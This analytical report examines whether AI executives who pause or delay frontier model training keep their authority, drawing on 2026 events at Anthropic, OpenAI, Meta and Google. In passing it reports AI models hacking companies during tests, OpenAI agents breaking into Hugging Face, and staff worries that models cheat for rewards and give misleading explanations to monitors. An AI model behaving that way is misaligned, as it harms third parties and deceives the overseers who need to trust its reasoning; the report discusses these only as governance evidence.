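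On 31 August Anthropic disclosed that it had stopped outside cyber evaluations and had paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. An environment is a simulated setting in which a model attempts tasks during training. The rest of the training can continue while some environments are paused, so this halt was among the least disruptive.

On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it would start pre-training its next model, the first stage in which a model learns patterns from huge amounts of data, in January instead of November. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic wanted to protect the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) from theft and to improve its alignment (Ortutay 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model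 by at least 6 weeks*, he called the delay very substantial because leading American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart". If the gap is three months, a six-week delay is half of it.

Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to security, monitoring and alignment, mostly from the teams that train and run its models, and it is now moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders (Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*). Departure statistics don't capture these moves, which count against the selection claim if the people who move keep their rank. The moves could also bring people into safety work who have no wish to halt anything.

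Tech Trenches doubts that the delay matters much. Anthropic had already disclosed the delay as a risk to its revenue and progress in the prospectus for its stock market listing, filed on 26 October. Nobody outside the company saw the original start date, and the products due that autumn arrived on time. The author still believes that Anthropic moved the date, because a false statement in a prospectus can bring legal penalties.

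Investors knew about the delay from the prospectus and still bought $81 billion of shares on 19 November, in the largest initial public offering on record. The price later dipped below the $83 offer price, then rose about 8% to $98.85 in early trading on 30 November, according to a Reuters report relayed by Parekh (2026) in *AI*. An index provider was adding the shares to its indexes that day, which forces some funds to buy, so the rise may have been unrelated to Amodei's announcement. But there is no sign that the delay made investors want a different chief executive.

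Removing Amodei may also be hard. Yicai reported in August that Anthropic planned to give its founders shares with extra votes before the listing, to protect them from pressure by public shareholders. If that plan went ahead, his position is now closer to Zuckerberg's than to Altman's.

Anthropic has also delayed the full internal deployment of one frontier model and suspended the general release of new ones, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026). The suspension will last until Anthropic is better at detecting misuse, so it could become more expensive than the delay to pre-training. Some models go unreleased without a halt. In August Anthropic described a "Model 2" that its staff used heavily but that it didn't plan to release, and said that training exploratory models of this kind was normal (Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no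 plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026)).

### Meta and Google

In September 2026 Zuckerberg said that Meta had delayed a Muse model over safety and security concerns, ETV Bharat reported. A month earlier Meta had disclosed that a Muse model had hacked another company during a test. Zuckerberg implied that the industry did not need a general slowdown. Nobody could have dismissed him for the delay, since he holds most of the shareholder votes, so the case cannot test the second part of the claim. It suggests that a leader with secure control will sometimes halt without asking rivals to do the same.

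Google kept releasing models. In September it disclosed that its Gemini AI had broken into three companies during a test in May, and between mid-October and 18 November it released four Gemini 4 models, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a repost hostile to Amodei. OpenAI and Anthropic therefore held back while at least one large rival did not, and the claim predicts that their leaders face the most pressure in this situation.

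### What the leaders have asked for

AI companies don't always hold back when their executives warn about AI. The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks, then releasing bigger models* reports that in June 2026 both companies published papers on how fast AI was outrunning regulation, and that within the same two weeks both released their most powerful models yet and filed confidentially to go public. The proposals that followed the summer's incidents are more specific.

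On 6 September OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), wrote in *An Alien Mind* that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He said OpenAI would "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed" and hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until the industry had shared safety standards. His strongest argument for carrying on was the need for capable models to defend against other AI systems. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*, points out that he published the essay three days after OpenAI began releasing Astra.

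Pachocki sided with Altman in November 2023 and later succeeded Ilya Sutskever as chief scientist, yet he has publicly promised to stop alone if necessary. That promise is a reason to doubt that the succession removed willingness to halt from the post. He traces his concern to a night in mid-2023 when he and a colleague saw the first good results from training reasoning models and wondered how to alert people, though he told this story three years later. Perhaps OpenAI selected for loyalty to its chief executive, and that loyalty had little to do with how people felt about halts.

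Six days after Pachocki's essay, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up. He added that this did not mean halting training. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on the day he announced the pre-training delay, he called for laws to set the pace. Under his proposal, regulators could block training or release if a model posed an unacceptable risk, and a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build the next one. Anthropic now waits 14 days. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, Amodei describes this wait and the company's other voluntary steps as experiments, not permanent commitments.

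Amodei still calls a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first, but he says Anthropic would stop if it concluded it couldn't build AI safely. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks Amodei's measures are far too small. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and negotiate an international slowdown, because he expects that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China. By that standard, no frontier developer has a chief executive who is willing to halt, since none is prepared to stop for years.

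Pachocki would base the common limits he proposed on 22 November partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Suppose a model reads a passage of n tokens (words or parts of words), and p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next. Then:

L = −(1/n) × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ), and perplexity = e^L

The first quantity, L, is the cross-entropy loss. If the model always gives the right token a probability of one half, L is 0.69 and the perplexity is 2, as if the model were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Exame gives losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, and *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) puts OpenAI's newest models below 0.8. Assuming natural logarithms, the perplexities are about 2.7, 2.5 and less than 2.2. Pachocki expects unknown new abilities to appear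 at a loss of 0.68 to 0.70.

A limit set close to the present level would soon stop OpenAI's own research, while a distant one would not constrain it for years. Bloomberg noted that Pachocki didn't name the first limit or say when it should apply, so it is too early to say that the proposal commits OpenAI to giving anything up. The proposal would also be hard to enforce. OpenAI measured its figures on its own internal code, which outsiders can't check. Other companies test on different data, and the measure misses gains made after pre-training.

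Altman called the proposal the most important thing OpenAI had published in some time. He has wavered on whether safety should depend on rivals. In September he told staff that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary pause with other companies, and at a conference he said that no company should let its safety depend on what its rivals do, according to Stanciuc. In an essay on 30 November, he and Brockman called for shared standards so that cautious companies don't fall behind. He has also postponed OpenAI's stock market listing until 2027, telling Fortune that it would be unwise to list now because of worries about safety (Exame). The delay may be his most expensive decision of the year, and it also frees him for a while from public shareholders who might object to a halt.

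### What employees have asked for

*Pacing the Frontier*, the employees' appeal of July 2026, gave the campaign the phrase that Amodei used in his title two months later. Ordinary staff probably took little risk by signing it, because leaders such as Amodei had signed it too. Current OpenAI employees had signed the 2024 *Right to Warn* letter only anonymously. The change suggests that supporting a general slowdown had become more acceptable inside these companies, but it doesn't show that objecting to a particular launch had.

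Anonymous staff went further in interviews that Axios published on 24 November. Its reporters spoke to more than two dozen people who knew about the internal debates at OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic, OpenAI grapple with unreleased AI models, Axios reports*, some wanted the companies to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and others wanted them to stop training new ones. Their two main reasons were that models learn to cheat for rewards during reinforcement learning, and that the most advanced ones increasingly hide their reasoning or write misleading explanations for the people monitoring them.

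Several sources in TMZ's *Anthropic and OpenAI Staff Worried Models Becoming Too Powerful to Ever Release* (2026) felt that top executives were out of touch with the risks, and some feared executives would put profit first. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that new safety requirements could slow releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said the company might hold models back even when this was costly, and that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

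The interviews show that people willing to halt AI systems still work at both companies, so selection has not removed them all. They suggest that these people are more common in the lower ranks than at the top, a pattern that promotion contests of the kind Goel and Thakor describe could produce. But employees who want a halt are more likely to talk to a reporter about it, and executives may know things their staff don't, including what rivals and governments are doing.

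### Whether selection is weak

The simplest reading of the halts is that competition has little effect on who holds authority. The evidence extends beyond the chief executives. Pachocki has kept his post after calling for a slowdown, researchers' objections apparently stopped GPT-6.1 Astra, and OpenAI's foundation appointed Paul Christiano to the committee that can block releases.

Too little time has passed for the executives' survival in their posts to be much evidence that halts carry no penalty. As an illustration with invented numbers, a chief executive might normally have a 10% chance of losing the post in a year, and a 30% chance after a costly halt. Over the three and a half months from OpenAI's announcement in mid-August to the end of November, an executive would have a 97% chance of keeping the post at the lower risk and a 90% chance at the higher one. The chance that both Altman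 and Amodei would keep their posts is then 94% if halts carry no penalty and 81% if they triple the risk, so their survival is only 1.16 times as likely without a penalty. Even after a full year, the ratio would be about 1.7.

One test set out at the start of this report is whether someone who orders a costly halt has the same authority a year later. Altman still had his a year after halting the GPT-4o update, but that halt cost almost nothing. The expensive halts reach their one-year mark in 2027, Mythos in February and OpenAI's pauses in August and September.

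### Whether selection spares the people at the top

Competition might reduce the authority of safety staff but not of chief executives. The best evidence for this is that OpenAI shelved a model and dismissed three safety researchers within the same week. The events of November 2023 also support this, since the staff's loyalty would protect a chief executive who supports a halt but not a researcher who demands one.

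On this reading, the claim would be half right, and the true half could still do damage. Losing the people who raise alarms would, like the "liars' club", leave a chief executive who is willing to halt with no reason to do so.

But the evidence that safety staff lose out consists of a few disputed dismissals and some resignations, with no good comparison to other staff. Anthropic's transfer of more than 100 people into safety work is evidence against that claim. The claim will look much stronger if most of the researchers who objected to GPT-6.1 Astra have left by the autumn of 2027 and their colleagues have not.

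### Whether leaders can afford only short or shared halts

Apart from Mythos, no temporary halt of known length has yet lasted much more than two months. The longer halts that leaders have proposed all depend on other companies taking part. The clearest example is Anthropic, which imposes a 14-day waiting period on itself but asks Congress for 60 to 90 days for everyone. UNN attributes the gap to pressure from investors to keep up in the race.

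Mythos seems to be the exception, but it may confirm the pattern. Amodei said Anthropic had a lead of several months at the time, and since February its policy has been not to pause without a significant lead. A company that is ahead can halt for about as long as its lead lasts. If so, people willing to halt keep their authority because they never use it beyond what their company can easily bear, and there is no evidence from the past two years about what happens to someone who would.

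OpenAI's August pause fits less well, because its main rival was growing faster and was not pausing then. A halt may also be short because engineers have fixed the problem. The test is whether a company resumes when it has met its safety conditions or when a competitor gets ahead. Amodei has said that Anthropic will extend its delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. If it does so while Google continues to release stronger models, that would count against this reading. If it starts on time, outsiders will not learn much, because Anthropic alone decides whether its progress is good enough. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi argues that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing despite near-term disadvantages, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes has no real choice.

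### Whether the cost of halting has changed for a while

Most of the halts came after July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic, Meta and Google later disclosed similar incidents. Since then the US Federal Trade Commission has begun investigating the industry, California has sued OpenAI, and the Democrats, who are likely to press for safety rules, have won control of Congress. A chief executive would have risked more by carrying on as before than by pausing.

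Investors may have changed their view too. In June, before the incidents, they were expected to value AI companies less if the government delayed their releases (Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026)). Five months later, Anthropic's shares rose on the day it announced a delay. The comparison is loose because a delay a company chooses worries investors less than one a government imposes, and index funds were buying that day.

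This reading explains the timing better than the others. It does not easily explain Mythos, which Anthropic began to hold back five months before the break-in, or the delay to pre-training, which Amodei says was unrelated to any incident. But he made that decision in a year full of incidents, so it is hard to separate from them.

If halting has become safer for leaders only temporarily, it is because the public, the courts and investors currently reward caution. That protection would fade as memories fade, and the record of the banks after 1998 suggests that this can happen within a decade. A clear test would be an expensive halt ordered in a quiet year by a chief executive whose company is behind.
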